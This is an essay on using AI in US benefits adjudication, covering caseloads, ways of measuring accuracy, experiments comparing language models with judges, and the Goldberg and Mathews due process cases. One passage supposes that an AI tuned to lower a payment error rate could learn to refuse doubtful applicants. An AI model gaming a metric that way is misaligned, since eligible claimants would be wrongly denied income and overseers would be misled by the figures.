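# What fair procedure offers beyond accuracy when AI helps decide benefits and rights

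## How agencies decide claims, and what a procedure can be good for

In administrative adjudication, a government agency rather than a court decides individual cases. Agencies decide whether a person with a bad back gets disability benefits, whether a cook who quit gets unemployment pay, and whether an immigrant may stay in the country. In the United States, they decide more cases a year than all the federal courts combined (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). Lawyers call it mass adjudication when an agency handles very large numbers of similar claims, as with disability and unemployment benefits.

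Officials have begun to hand parts of this work to AI. Software already sorts medical records for disability examiners, and some state agencies want it to do much more. If an AI decided claims more accurately than human judges do, would claimants lose anything? The question is partly legal and partly philosophical. Accuracy here means the share of decisions that reach the result the law requires on the true facts, and human adjudicators err often enough that an AI could plausibly do better. If a procedure exists only to get results right, claimants would lose nothing and benefit considerably. But if a procedure can also treat a person well or badly, whatever the result, the answer depends partly on what the AI would replace. For most claims it would replace an official reading a file, since only a minority of claimants ever speak to a judge.

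### A disability claim from application to court

A fifty-year-old warehouse worker who can no longer do her job because of a spinal problem might apply for disability benefits from the Social Security Administration. This federal agency runs one disability program for people with a sufficient work history and another for people with very low incomes and few assets. To qualify, she must show that a medical condition keeps her from any substantial work and that it will last at least a year or end in death. A local field office takes her application and passes it to a disability determination service, a state office that makes the medical decision. The federal agency funds these state offices and sets their policy, but the examiners are state employees.

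The examiner then collects evidence. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025) reports that records for one claimant can run past 1,000 pages, about 80 percent of them unstructured. By one estimate, half of the evidence repeats reports of earlier visits. Other claimants have almost no records because they have no insurance or have been homeless. The examiner decides from the file, usually without meeting the claimant. The claimant learns the result from a letter that gives reasons and explains how to appeal.

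If the answer is no, she can ask for a reconsideration, in which the same state office looks at the claim again. After a second refusal she can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who decides appeals. At the hearing she speaks directly to the judge, who can ask how long she can sit, or what happened on the day she tried to go back to work. AARP, the membership organisation for older Americans, says that about 90 percent of these hearings now take place remotely and that claimants' chance of winning is around half. Chronicle Legal's *Social Security Hearing System Dashboard*, a private compilation of agency data, gives an approval rate of 57.6 percent for the year to July 2026. Judges therefore grant a great many claims that were refused earlier, but a reversal does not prove that the examiner misjudged the file, because the claimant may have become sicker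 or brought new evidence.

The judge issues a written decision. A claimant who loses can ask the agency's Appeals Council to review it, and the council may decline, decide the case itself or send it back to a judge. After that she has 60 days to sue in a federal district court, according to Chronicle Legal's *Appeals Council Statistics*. That suit is the first time anyone outside the agencies looks at her claim.

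Unemployment benefits follow a similar path, with the large difference that the employer also has a stake in the result. The state agency asks whether the claimant earned enough in the relevant period and whether she lost the job through no fault of her own. It also notifies the employer, who may respond that she quit without good reason or was dismissed for misconduct. If the accounts conflict, an adjudicator sends questions to one or both sides, which can take weeks. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a claimant who mentions in passing that she worried about staffing and safety at work. The adjudicator has to recognize that this remark might decide the claim, then ask questions to determine whether her worries meet the legal standard for quitting. A layoff that the employer does not dispute needs almost none of this. Either side can appeal to an administrative law judge. Separately,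 federal and state reviewers examine a random sample of decisions every quarter as a form of quality assurance, an agency's routine checking for errors in its own work.

### Caseloads, waits and staff

The Social Security Administration's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals* gives these totals for disability claims in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025:

| Stage | Who decides | Received | Decided | Waiting | Average days |
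|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | State examiner | 2,105,000 | 2,361,000 | 885,000 | 226 |
| Reconsideration | State examiner | 648,000 | 605,000 | 370,000 | 241 |
| Hearing | Administrative law judge | 414,000 | 395,000 | 281,000 | 284 |

A claimant who faced the average wait at every stage would spend 751 days, a little over two years, waiting for the agency, not counting the time she needs to prepare each appeal. The agencies made about six first decisions for every case they closed at the hearing stage. Hearings also take more labour. The state offices complete 276 cases per person per working year, and the hearing offices complete 83.

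The first queue is much shorter than at its peak. In *Statement for the Record*, the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano (2026), told two House subcommittees in June 2026 that 862,000 first claims were pending, down from 1.26 million two years earlier. The average wait had fallen from 233 days to 184, and the agency was aiming for 140. By the end of September, the number pending had risen to 911,000, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news summary of the agency's own announcement. The announcement compares that figure with 2024, but the queue had grown slightly from 885,000 in September 2025.

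The number of cases waiting for a hearing rose 30 percent in ten months, from 278,526 at the start of October 2025 to 362,272 at the end of July 2026, according to the Social Security Administration's *Caseload Analysis Report* (2026). Over the same months the number of judges on duty fell from 990 to 922. The average time to a decision still looks good, at 275 days in July, but it covers only finished cases. Among the cases still waiting, the share older than 120 days rose from 51 to 62 percent. The hearing offices received 432,000 cases in those ten months, more than in the whole of the previous year. Faster work on first claims is probably part of the reason, since examiners who clear a backlog also issue refusals sooner, and some of those refusals become appeals. An AI that sped up first decisions could have the same effect, unless claimants had less cause to appeal.

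The agency is doing all this with fewer people. In figures sent to Senator Susan Collins, the Social Security Administration counted 48,430 full-time permanent staff in April 2026, 15 percent fewer than in fiscal year 2024. Staffing at the state offices also fell, from 13,017 work years in fiscal 2025 to an estimated 12,561 in 2026, according to the agency's *FY27 Budget Summary Table and Other Key Tables*. A National Academy of Social Insurance task force attributes the backlog mainly to understaffing and turnover, and the academy warns against expecting AI to eliminate it.

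### Where AI can enter

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes three waves of AI in state benefits offices: software to detect fraud, then chatbots to answer claimants' questions, then tools to help adjudicate claims. The step in the claim that the AI takes over is a more useful guide to what a claimant might lose.

The mildest use of software is sorting. Some state disability examiners use a program named IMAGEN to search a claimant's medical records and put the important evidence first. For decades the Social Security Administration has also used predictive models to select applications for faster review, and other software groups similar appeals so that staff can specialise. A human still reads the file and decides. But an examiner with a 1,000-page file will read some pages closely and others hardly at all, so a program that orders the pages has some influence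 on the outcome.

AI can also help find facts. Magesh and colleagues built a system for Colorado's unemployment agency and tested it in a randomised trial. One language model reads the claimant's and employer's statements and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks among the topics and adds instructions. A second model then drafts questions, which she edits, deletes or adds to before sending them. Adjudicators had been doing this by hand, many using private spreadsheets of old questions they had built up over years.

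The Social Security Administration told the National Academy's task force that it might use generative AI later in the claim process, to help write decisions. It already uses a program named Insight to check judges' draft decisions for weaknesses and inconsistencies.

An AI that recommends goes further, because it proposes the result. If a human then makes the final decision, the procedure is a hybrid. If no human does, the AI decides. In practice, the difference depends on how much the human really checks, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. An official who approves 200 recommendations in an afternoon may not have decided any of those cases. Ho and colleagues find that states are also unsure how far an AI may legally go, because federal rules require civil servants to determine eligibility for benefits and also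 require states to contract out technology. Some states have gone ahead anyway. One understaffed agency claimed that its system had learned all of the state's eligibility rules on its own and cleared a huge backlog in a month.

The importance of each of these roles depends on the stage of the claim. An AI that made first decisions on disability claims would replace an examiner the claimant would never have met, and she could still go on to a hearing. If an AI decided the appeal, it would replace the one official who listens to her. Arguments about the value of being heard therefore matter much more for appeals, unless agencies start using automated first decisions as a reason to cut back appeals.

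It also matters whether the AI grants or denies the claim. An automatic grant gives the claimant what she asked for, so she has little to contest and will rarely miss talking to an official. If the grant is a mistake, the public pays for it, and the claimant may later have to pay the money back. A mistaken denial leaves someone without income, and it stands unless she appeals. Automatic grants are therefore usually easier to justify, but there are exceptions. An agency can accept that a claimant is disabled but date the disability later than she does, which costs her back pay. An employer may also regard a grant of unemployment benefits as a finding against it.

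### Two kinds of value

Suppose the warehouse worker's records show normal strength on the day a doctor examined her. At the hearing she explains that she can lift a box once but then has to lie down for the afternoon. The judge, who had been inclined to refuse the claim, believes her and rightly grants it. The hearing had instrumental value, which is the value a procedure has because it leads to better results. Now suppose the judge had already decided from the file to grant the claim, again rightly, and nothing said at the hearing could have changed that. The hearing may still have been worth holding because the worker got to speak for herself to the official with power over her income. If so, it had dignitary value, which is the value a procedure has because it treats the person with respect, whatever the result.

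A more accurate AI would weaken the instrumental case for a hearing, though it might not remove it, and would leave the dignitary case unchanged. An AI that worked only from the file would have missed the fact about the afternoons, which was not in anyone's notes. Before concluding that an AI can decide claims without hearings, one would have to ask whether its accuracy depends on evidence that only hearings produce.

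A procedure may have several features worth keeping, and each could be valuable in either way or both. Voice is the claimant's chance to tell the decision-maker her side before the decision. Reasons let her see why she won or lost, and whether the agency understood her claim. The chance to contest lets her take the decision to someone with the power to change it. A human decider can answer for the result and knows at first hand what losing an income might mean, though people may dispute whether that should count for much. Equal treatment means similar claims get similar results, whichever official handles them. Speed means the answer comes while it can still help the claimant.

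The record of human adjudication suggests that speed and equal treatment are matters of fairness to claimants as well as efficiency for the agency. The National Academy reports that for many years some administrative law judges in disability cases granted 10 percent of claims while others granted 90 percent. The agency has since narrowed the gap but not closed it. A claimant assigned to one of the severe judges had a complaint about fairness, even if the judge listened patiently. Delay also harms claimants. Magesh and colleagues cite figures from 2017 showing that injured veterans waited five to seven years on average for the outcome of a disability appeal, and that an estimated 7 percent died before receiving one. Disability claimants who cannot pay for food, shelter or medicine may send the Social Security Administration a "dire need" letter asking for a faster decision, so the agency accepts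 that delay harms some people more than others.

Procedural due process, the US constitutional rule that government must use fair procedures before taking away life, liberty or property, has to accommodate all of these values at once, and they all take time from the same staff. In July 2026 the disability hearing offices closed 42,148 cases and received 41,787, so the queue barely changed. If each case had taken 10% longer because judges listened longer or explained their decisions more fully, the same staff would have closed about 3,800 fewer cases that month, leaving that many more people waiting.

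## What it means for an AI to be more accurate than a judge

An AI could decide those 42,000 cases much faster. Whether claimants would be better off depends on how many it decided correctly, and "correctly" can mean at least four things. Most experiments that compare AI with human judges measure one of the easier ones.

### Four measures of a correct decision

To measure accuracy against the true facts, someone has to establish those facts afterwards, which is slow and expensive, so testers often use a substitute. They may check whether a decision was correct given the documents the decider had. They may measure how often a system agrees with past human decisions, because agencies have millions of those on record. Or they may count how many decisions are upheld on appeal.

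The warehouse worker's claim shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose an AI reads her file, which doesn't mention the afternoons she spends lying down, and refuses the claim. The refusal is wrong on the true facts but may well be right on the file. It also agrees with the state examiners, who refused her twice on the same records. Whether it is overturned on appeal depends mostly on her. If she is too discouraged to appeal, the refusal stands and counts as a success. If she appeals and wins by telling a judge about the afternoons, it counts as a failure, although the AI made no mistake with the documents it had.

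Agreement with past decisions is easy to measure, but on its own it can't show that an AI is better than the officials who made them. Suppose officials decide 80 percent of claims correctly. An AI that always agreed with them would be right 80 percent of the time, while an AI that never made a mistake would agree with them in only 80 percent of cases. If an AI agrees with them in 85 percent of cases, its accuracy could be anywhere from 65 to 95 percent, depending on how many of the disagreements are over claims the officials got wrong.

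Appeals are a misleading measure of accuracy because claimants choose whether to bring them. Nobody rechecks the refusals that claimants accept, and a claimant who wrongly receives benefits has no reason to appeal.

### How often human officials get it wrong

The best evidence on human error comes from unemployment insurance. State agencies draw random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent state investigators audit them, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Data Summary*. *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023), by the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group for workers, explains that investigators of denied claims verify the facts in the file, obtain missing information and do new fact-finding. Their findings therefore come close to measuring accuracy on the true facts.

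The U.S. Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) reports that, by this measure, 12.4 percent of denials based on how the worker left the job were wrong in 2022, up from 7.6 percent in 2002. For denials on other grounds, such as not being available for work, the figure was 11.6 percent. The error rate for denials based on insufficient past earnings was higher in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, at 17.68 percent nationally and 45 percent in New Mexico, according to NELP. Deciding whether someone earned enough is close to arithmetic, so software should do it well if the wage records are right.

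The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poor households buy food, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees the states that run it. In fiscal year 2023, states made some error in 44.5 percent of the cases in which they denied, ended or suspended benefits, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. Magesh and colleagues write that 44 percent of SNAP denials are incorrect, which appears to be this rate. But the rate also includes late letters, unclear letters and skipped procedural steps. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17 percent of these cases. An unclear letter can harm a claimant, but it doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

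Error rates also vary by state. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives combined error rates for fiscal year 2024 that range from 7 percent in South Dakota to 82 percent in Georgia. An AI that beat the national average could still do worse than officials in the states with the lowest rates.

The spread in disability judges' grant rates gives a rough lower bound on their error. The National Academy reported rates ranging from 10 to 90 percent. Suppose the judges at the two ends of that range received the same mix of claims, and half of the claims deserved a grant. The severe judge then wrongly refused at least 40 in every 100 claims, and the generous judge wrongly granted at least 40. Whatever share deserved a grant, the two judges' average error would be at least 40 percent. This bound doesn't apply to a typical judge, because these judges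 were extremes and judges in different places may see different claims. Judges with similar grant rates may also be inaccurate, since two judges who each grant half of the same claims could disagree about every one of them.

Human performance also changes with working conditions. In the Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues, fact-finding with AI help was much better than that in the agency's historical files, but no better than what adjudicators produced without AI in the same trial. If the researchers had compared the AI only with the old files, they would have credited it with an improvement that adjudicators made without it.

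### AI in the judge's chair

Two experiments put an AI in the place of federal judges. In the first, described in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a simulated war crimes appeal that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 judges. The judges had to uphold or overturn the conviction of a commander who had supplied forces that committed atrocities. Some received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others one that undercut it. The defendant was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and ridiculed the court, a difference that Spamann and Klöhn treated as legally irrelevant. OpenAI's GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

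GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of the defendant's character. The precedent made no significant difference to the judges, who upheld the conviction more often when the defendant was unrepentant than when he was sympathetic. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that case, GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, while about 40 percent of the judges did. Three of the 31 judges also wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their own decision, which GPT-4o never did.

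Other models were less consistently indifferent to sympathy than GPT-4o. Posner and Saran later ran four of them at two settings each, and sympathy affected the outcome in four of the eight runs, once in the wrong direction. These models read the full documents, while GPT-4o could not take in the whole record and read summaries of the precedent and of a trial judgment of about 164,000 words. Posner and Saran suspect that the summaries left out the sympathy cues. But Spamann and Klöhn had put those cues in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so there may be another explanation.

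The other experiment, in Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeats a test that Klerman and Spamann gave to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court must follow a rule that selects the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must apply a standard that selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both friends lived. The accident always happened in either Kansas or Nebraska and the friends always lived in the other, so the right answer depended on whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota.

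GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 of its runs, while the judges reached it 52 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. Older models did worse: GPT-4o scored 90 percent, o4-mini 79 percent, and GPT-4.1 50 percent. GPT-4.1 was perfectly consistent, but it always chose the law of the friends' home state, which was correct when the court was in South Dakota and wrong when it was in Wyoming.

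Judges normally have clerks, colleagues and more than the 50 minutes they had here, so 52 percent probably understates how well they do in real cases. A more important limit for benefits claims is that both experiments supplied the facts. In the car accident case, an earlier judge had written the findings. GPT-5 therefore showed that it could apply law to settled facts better than judges who were short of time, but neither experiment tested how well it or the judges could find out what happened.

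### When the law allows more than one answer

Posner and Saran themselves doubt that the South Dakota standard has a single right answer. Courts must consider, among other factors, where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, car rental and medical treatment all took place in Kansas. If the standard permits that reasoning, the judge made no error.

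The Wyoming cases avoid this problem because the rule there has one answer. The judges were right about 77 percent of the time in those cases, weighting the four versions equally, compared with 45 percent for South Dakota. Counting only the Wyoming cases, GPT-5's lead is closer to 23 points than 48. This figure is rough because only about eight judges saw each version.

Benefits law is full of standards like South Dakota's. A worker who quits may need "good cause", and a pay cut may justify quitting only if it was unreasonable. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employer who cuts a worker's pay from $35 an hour to $25. Colorado's guidance tells the adjudicator to consider whether the cut applied to everyone in the same class of workers, the state of the economy and the employer's finances. Two careful adjudicators could weigh these factors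 differently and reach different but lawful decisions. A fair measure of accuracy would count both as correct, but the claimants could still complain of unequal treatment. An AI could help with that by applying the standard in the same way to everyone.

Someone would still have to decide where "good cause" begins, and the choice of model might settle that by accident. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which researchers asked five AI systems whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side would receive full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. The systems were advising a party to the contract, and they might behave differently as judges. Still, an agency's choice of system could change what counts as "good cause" across a whole state without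 any debate.

A harder objection is that judges sometimes depart from a clear rule on purpose, and may be right to. In the car accident experiment, the law required the cap on damages in 46 percent of the judges' cases, but only 31 percent of the judges applied it. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, a year or more after the judges took part. Legal realists, who hold that judges decide partly on moral and practical grounds, would see good judgment in the decisions that were scored as errors.

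Law students also took the war crimes test, and they followed precedent much as GPT-4o did. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The argument is weaker than it sounds, because students lack many things that judges have but aren't necessarily worse at every part of the job. Long experience could teach a judge when to bend a rule, or it could just make the judge more confident in personal preferences. No judge in the war crimes test mentioned sympathy as a reason, so nobody could examine whether it was a good one.

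The realist defence is weaker still for mass adjudication. Other courts can follow or correct a court that bends a rule openly, but when hundreds of judges bend rules quietly, a claimant's result depends on which judge she gets. A benefits system may still need people who can show mercy, but the realist defence is a poor reason to count their departures from the rules as accurate.

### Whether the answers are stable

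In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that language models are not ready to interpret legal texts or write judges' opinions, and they describe two gaps. The reliability gap is that small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of a question can reverse the answer. The epistemic gap is that a model's predictions about text, even when stable, may not measure what a law means, just as a large, careful survey of cereal buyers would not reveal the temperature of the sun.

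Newer models have partly closed the reliability gap. Posner and Saran reran their test after telling GPT-5 that it was part of an experiment and asking it to consider sympathy directly, and it still followed the law every time. But they used one dispute with carefully prepared papers. Claimants write in their own words, often badly, and a decision should not depend on how well they write.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested whether writing style affects how AI systems resolve consumers' complaints about financial companies. AI models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social class, and were instructed to keep every fact. Two small OpenAI models and a third system then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. On 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, the rate of monetary awards never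 differed between groups by more than half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time, depending on the system.

Some of the rewrites changed a fact. One AI auditor found a material change in 3.3 percent of the rewrites it checked and another in 11.7 percent, but the instability persisted among versions that neither had flagged. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style shrank most of the gaps between groups for one of the models but did little to reduce the individual instability.

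If each complaint has one right answer, whenever two versions receive different decisions, at least one decision is wrong. A disagreement rate of 6.3 percent therefore implies an error rate of at least about 3 percent from wording alone. That is well below the share of unemployment denials that auditors find wrong, but the tasks differ. Priest did not test whether style also sways human officials, though it may well do so.

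An agency could close much of the epistemic gap about AI systems' results by testing the systems against facts that investigators had established independently. If a system is right about 95 percent of audited claims, that is good evidence of its accuracy, however it works inside. The unemployment audits could already serve as such a test. An AI could decide the sampled claims before the investigators begin, and the agency could then compare both the AI's decisions and the original adjudicators' decisions with the investigators' findings. Grimmelmann and colleagues would still object that an AI can produce a fluent opinion without any legal reasoning behind it, and a good score would not resolve that objection.

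### Two systems with the same error rate

Suppose two AI systems each decide 1,000 claims, 500 of which deserve a grant, and each gets 100 wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 90 | 10 |
| Wrongful grants | 10 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Eligible claimants refused | 18% | 2% |
| Denials that are wrong | 15.5% | 2.4% |

Both systems are 90 percent accurate, but an eligible claimant is nine times as likely to be wrongly denied under System A. Which system is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrongful denial does as much harm as three wrongful grants, System A's errors add up to 280 units of harm and System B's to 120. A third system that wrongly denied 10 claims and wrongly granted 140 would be only 85 percent accurate, but its 170 units of harm would still be fewer than System A's. Someone who worried more about public money, or about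 claimants who later have to repay benefits, could reasonably reverse this ranking.

Using appeals to measure accuracy would make the comparison worse, because both systems would look nearly perfect. If a third of the wrongly denied claimants appealed and won, and nobody appealed a grant, 97 percent of System A's decisions and 99.7 percent of System B's would stand.

Official statistics have a similar gap. USDA (2026) announced that the payment error rate for food assistance was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, above the 6 percent threshold set by Congress. The rate combines overpayments and underpayments, but it covers only households that received benefits, so it leaves out families that a state wrongly turned away. A state could probably lower its rate by refusing more doubtful applicants, and an AI tuned to reduce the rate might learn to do the same.

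### Files that lack the deciding fact

When a file is incomplete, the right decision is often to find out more rather than to grant or deny. Afane and colleagues tested whether AI can recognise this. They wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law using the state agency's training materials, and deliberately left out facts needed for the decision in 56 percent of them. Four systems answered the questions with access to the statutes and official guidance: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, a Google tool for analysing documents.

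When the facts were complete, the systems were right 84 to 90 percent of the time. When facts were missing, they recognised the problem in only 15 percent of cases on average and gave an answer in the rest. A single missing fact was the hardest to spot, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each caught it just 7 percent of the time. The systems also erred in different directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact, so in practice it would have behaved like System A.

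When the researchers told GPT 5.2 to withhold judgment if critical information was missing, it identified 90 percent of the incomplete cases, up from 30 percent. But its score on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 percent, because it now withheld judgment on claims it could have decided. The large effect of changing the instructions is also evidence for the reliability gap.

Afane and colleagues avoided the trade-off by splitting the work into steps. One AI agent lists what the law requires, another checks each requirement against the facts, and a third reviews their work and decides whether any gap is serious enough to stop. The system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 89 percent on both complete and incomplete cases. When the researchers merged the reviewer with the checker, the score on incomplete cases fell to 70 percent. The researchers made the incomplete cases by removing facts cleanly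 from finished scenarios. Real files contain vague and conflicting accounts, so the method may do less well in an agency. But newer models have since overtaken all the ones they tested, and may need less help.

A system that notices a gap still has to get the missing fact from someone. In the pay-cut example, the outcome under Colorado law also depends on whether the worker objected to the new rate. She knows whether she did, but the system can't learn it from a file that doesn't mention it. Claimants often don't know which facts matter in law, so they leave them out until somebody asks. An official can ask in writing, and an AI can help draft the questions. At a hearing, the judge can also follow up on an unexpected answer immediately, as when the warehouse worker mentions her afternoons.

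Suppose 30 percent of disability files lack a decisive fact that only the claimant can supply. An AI that works from the file decides 95 percent of the complete files correctly and 60 percent of the incomplete ones, or 84.5 percent overall. A judge who hears every claimant, and learns the missing facts, decides 88 percent of cases correctly. The AI is better than the judge at applying the law to known facts, but claimants would get less accurate decisions if it replaced the hearing. If the AI also had the record of each hearing, it could reach 95 percent. The extra 10.5 points would come from what claimants said when a judge questioned them, so the AI's accuracy would already include part of the value of a hearing.

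## How American due process law came to centre on accuracy

A hearing that brings out missing facts makes decisions more accurate, but it takes up a judge's time while other claimants wait. American courts have had to decide when the Constitution requires an agency to hold one anyway. In a 1970 welfare case, the Supreme Court considered both accuracy and dignity. Six years later, it adopted a test based almost entirely on accuracy and cost.

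### Welfare recipients and the right to a hearing

Twenty people in New York City sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without first giving them notice or a hearing. Altagracia Guzman said she risked losing her payments for refusing to help the city sue her estranged husband. Juan DeJesus had lost his for refusing counselling for drug addiction, though he said he didn't use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint.

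After the lawsuits began, the city started requiring caseworkers who doubted that a recipient was still eligible to discuss their doubts with her. If a supervisor agreed that the payments should stop, the city sent her a letter with its reasons. She then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the decision. She could send a written statement but could not speak to that official. If the official ruled against her, the payments stopped at once. She could have a full hearing afterwards, and would receive the missed payments if she won.

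In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Before stopping payments, the city had to give the recipient its reasons in good time, let her present her evidence and arguments in person, and let her question the witnesses against her. She could bring a lawyer, although the city did not have to provide one. The official who decided had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the earlier decision, and had to give reasons based only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing.

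Most of the Court's reasons concerned mistakes. Few recipients could write well enough to make their case on paper. A written statement also could not respond to what the official thought important, and the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against a recipient could not be relied on to present the recipient's side. Mistakes were also unusually harmful because someone who wrongly lost welfare had nothing to live on while waiting for the later hearing.

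Justice William Brennan also wrote in the majority opinion of a national commitment to "foster the dignity and well-being of all persons". In context, dignity is mainly a reason for paying welfare, not for holding hearings as a show of respect. The hearing matters because it keeps the money going to people who qualify. Brennan wrote that it had "one function only", to protect recipients against wrongful termination. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer point out in *The New Due Process* that he later described the decision as also being about whether government treats citizens with dignity. That may well have been part of his motive, but the opinion gave later courts much more material on accuracy than on dignity.

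Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying people who might have obtained their benefits by fraud. He also thought the majority had simply balanced the recipient's interest against the government's, and that nobody could tell "what tomorrow's balance will be".

### The Mathews test

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and a strained back. In 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that his disability appeared to have ended. It gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency stopped his benefits. He could have asked for reconsideration and then a hearing,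 but he sued, arguing that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing before his benefits stopped.

He lost by six votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, told courts to weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of any additional safeguard;
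- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would cost.

This is the Mathews test, and courts still use it. Powell thought Eldridge had less at stake than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits don't depend on being poor. If he won later he would receive back pay, so a mistake would deprive him of the money only while he waited. Powell conceded that the wait was more than a year, but expected that savings, relatives or other public programmes would usually help. Brennan, dissenting, called this speculation. The Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

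Powell relied on the medical file in assessing the risk of error. Disability decisions usually depended on reports by specialists who had examined the worker, supported by X-rays and laboratory tests, whereas a welfare decision might depend on whether an official believed the recipient. Doctors could convey their findings well in writing. The worker could also learn from the questionnaire what information mattered, and could see the evidence and respond to it before the agency decided. Powell accepted that credibility would matter in some disability cases, but he wrote that procedural rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Under that reasoning, the warehouse worker who can lift a box once but then has to lie down all afternoon would count as an exception.

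The Court had poor evidence of how rare the exceptions were. Of the claimants who appealed after reconsideration, 58.6 percent won, but the reversal rate across all decisions, including those nobody appealed, was 3.3 percent. Powell gave little weight to either figure, because claimants could add evidence on appeal and had new medical examinations in 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases. He was right that neither figure is an error rate, but the Court was then applying a test about the risk of error without knowing how large that risk was.

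The government's costs included staff time for extra hearings and the benefits that ineligible people would collect while they waited for a hearing. Powell warned that this money might come from "the pockets of the deserving", since welfare budgets are limited.

The decision was about when a hearing must take place. Eldridge could still have one after his benefits stopped, and Powell repeated the rule that a person must have some form of hearing before losing property permanently. An agency that replaced that later hearing with an AI would go beyond what the Court allowed in 1976.

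### The test as an inequality

The Court wrote no formula, and Powell said that financial cost alone should not control the outcome. Still, the logic of the test is easier to see as an inequality. An agency should add a safeguard if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the probability of a wrongful decision without the safeguard, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the loss from a wrongful decision, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case.

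Suppose an agency is deciding whether to hold a hearing before it stops someone's disability benefits. Stopping them wrongly does $15,000 of harm, and a hearing costs an average of $600, including the benefits paid to ineligible people in the meantime. Officials working only from the file wrongly stop benefits in 12 percent of cases, and a hearing would cut this to 6 percent. A hearing therefore prevents an average of $900 of harm per case (0.06 × $15,000), which is more than it costs, so the agency should hold one.

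Now suppose an AI makes the first decision and is wrong in only 3 percent of cases. If a hearing again halves the errors, it is worth $225 and fails the test. Even a hearing that caught every mistake would be worth only $450. Once the error rate falls below C ÷ L, which is 4 percent here, no hearing at this price can pass, because a hearing can't prevent more errors than there are.

| First decision | Wrong without a hearing | Wrong with a hearing | Value of the hearing | Cost |
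|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 12% | 6% | $900 | $600 |
| AI | 3% | 1.5% | $225 | $600 |
| AI that misses facts outside the file | 6% | 1% | $750 | $600 |

The AI in the last row makes half as many mistakes as the officials, but a hearing is still worth its cost because most of the AI's mistakes come from gaps in the file that the claimant could fill. The inequality depends on how many errors the hearing would prevent, and an agency can't work that out from the AI's overall error rate. The agency would have to hold hearings in a sample of cases and count how often the result changed for the better.

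The size of the loss matters just as much. For a claimant with no savings who might lose her home, a wrongful decision could easily do $30,000 of harm. A perfect hearing would be worth $900 even with the better AI, and would pass. Powell and Brennan's disagreement over the Eldridges' circumstances was largely about L, the size of this loss.

### What Mashaw thought the test left out

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who had studied the disability programme closely, criticised the decision in an article the same year. Marcus and colleagues quote his complaint that the Court's approach "conceives of the values of procedure too narrowly". He thought it left out dignity and equality in particular.

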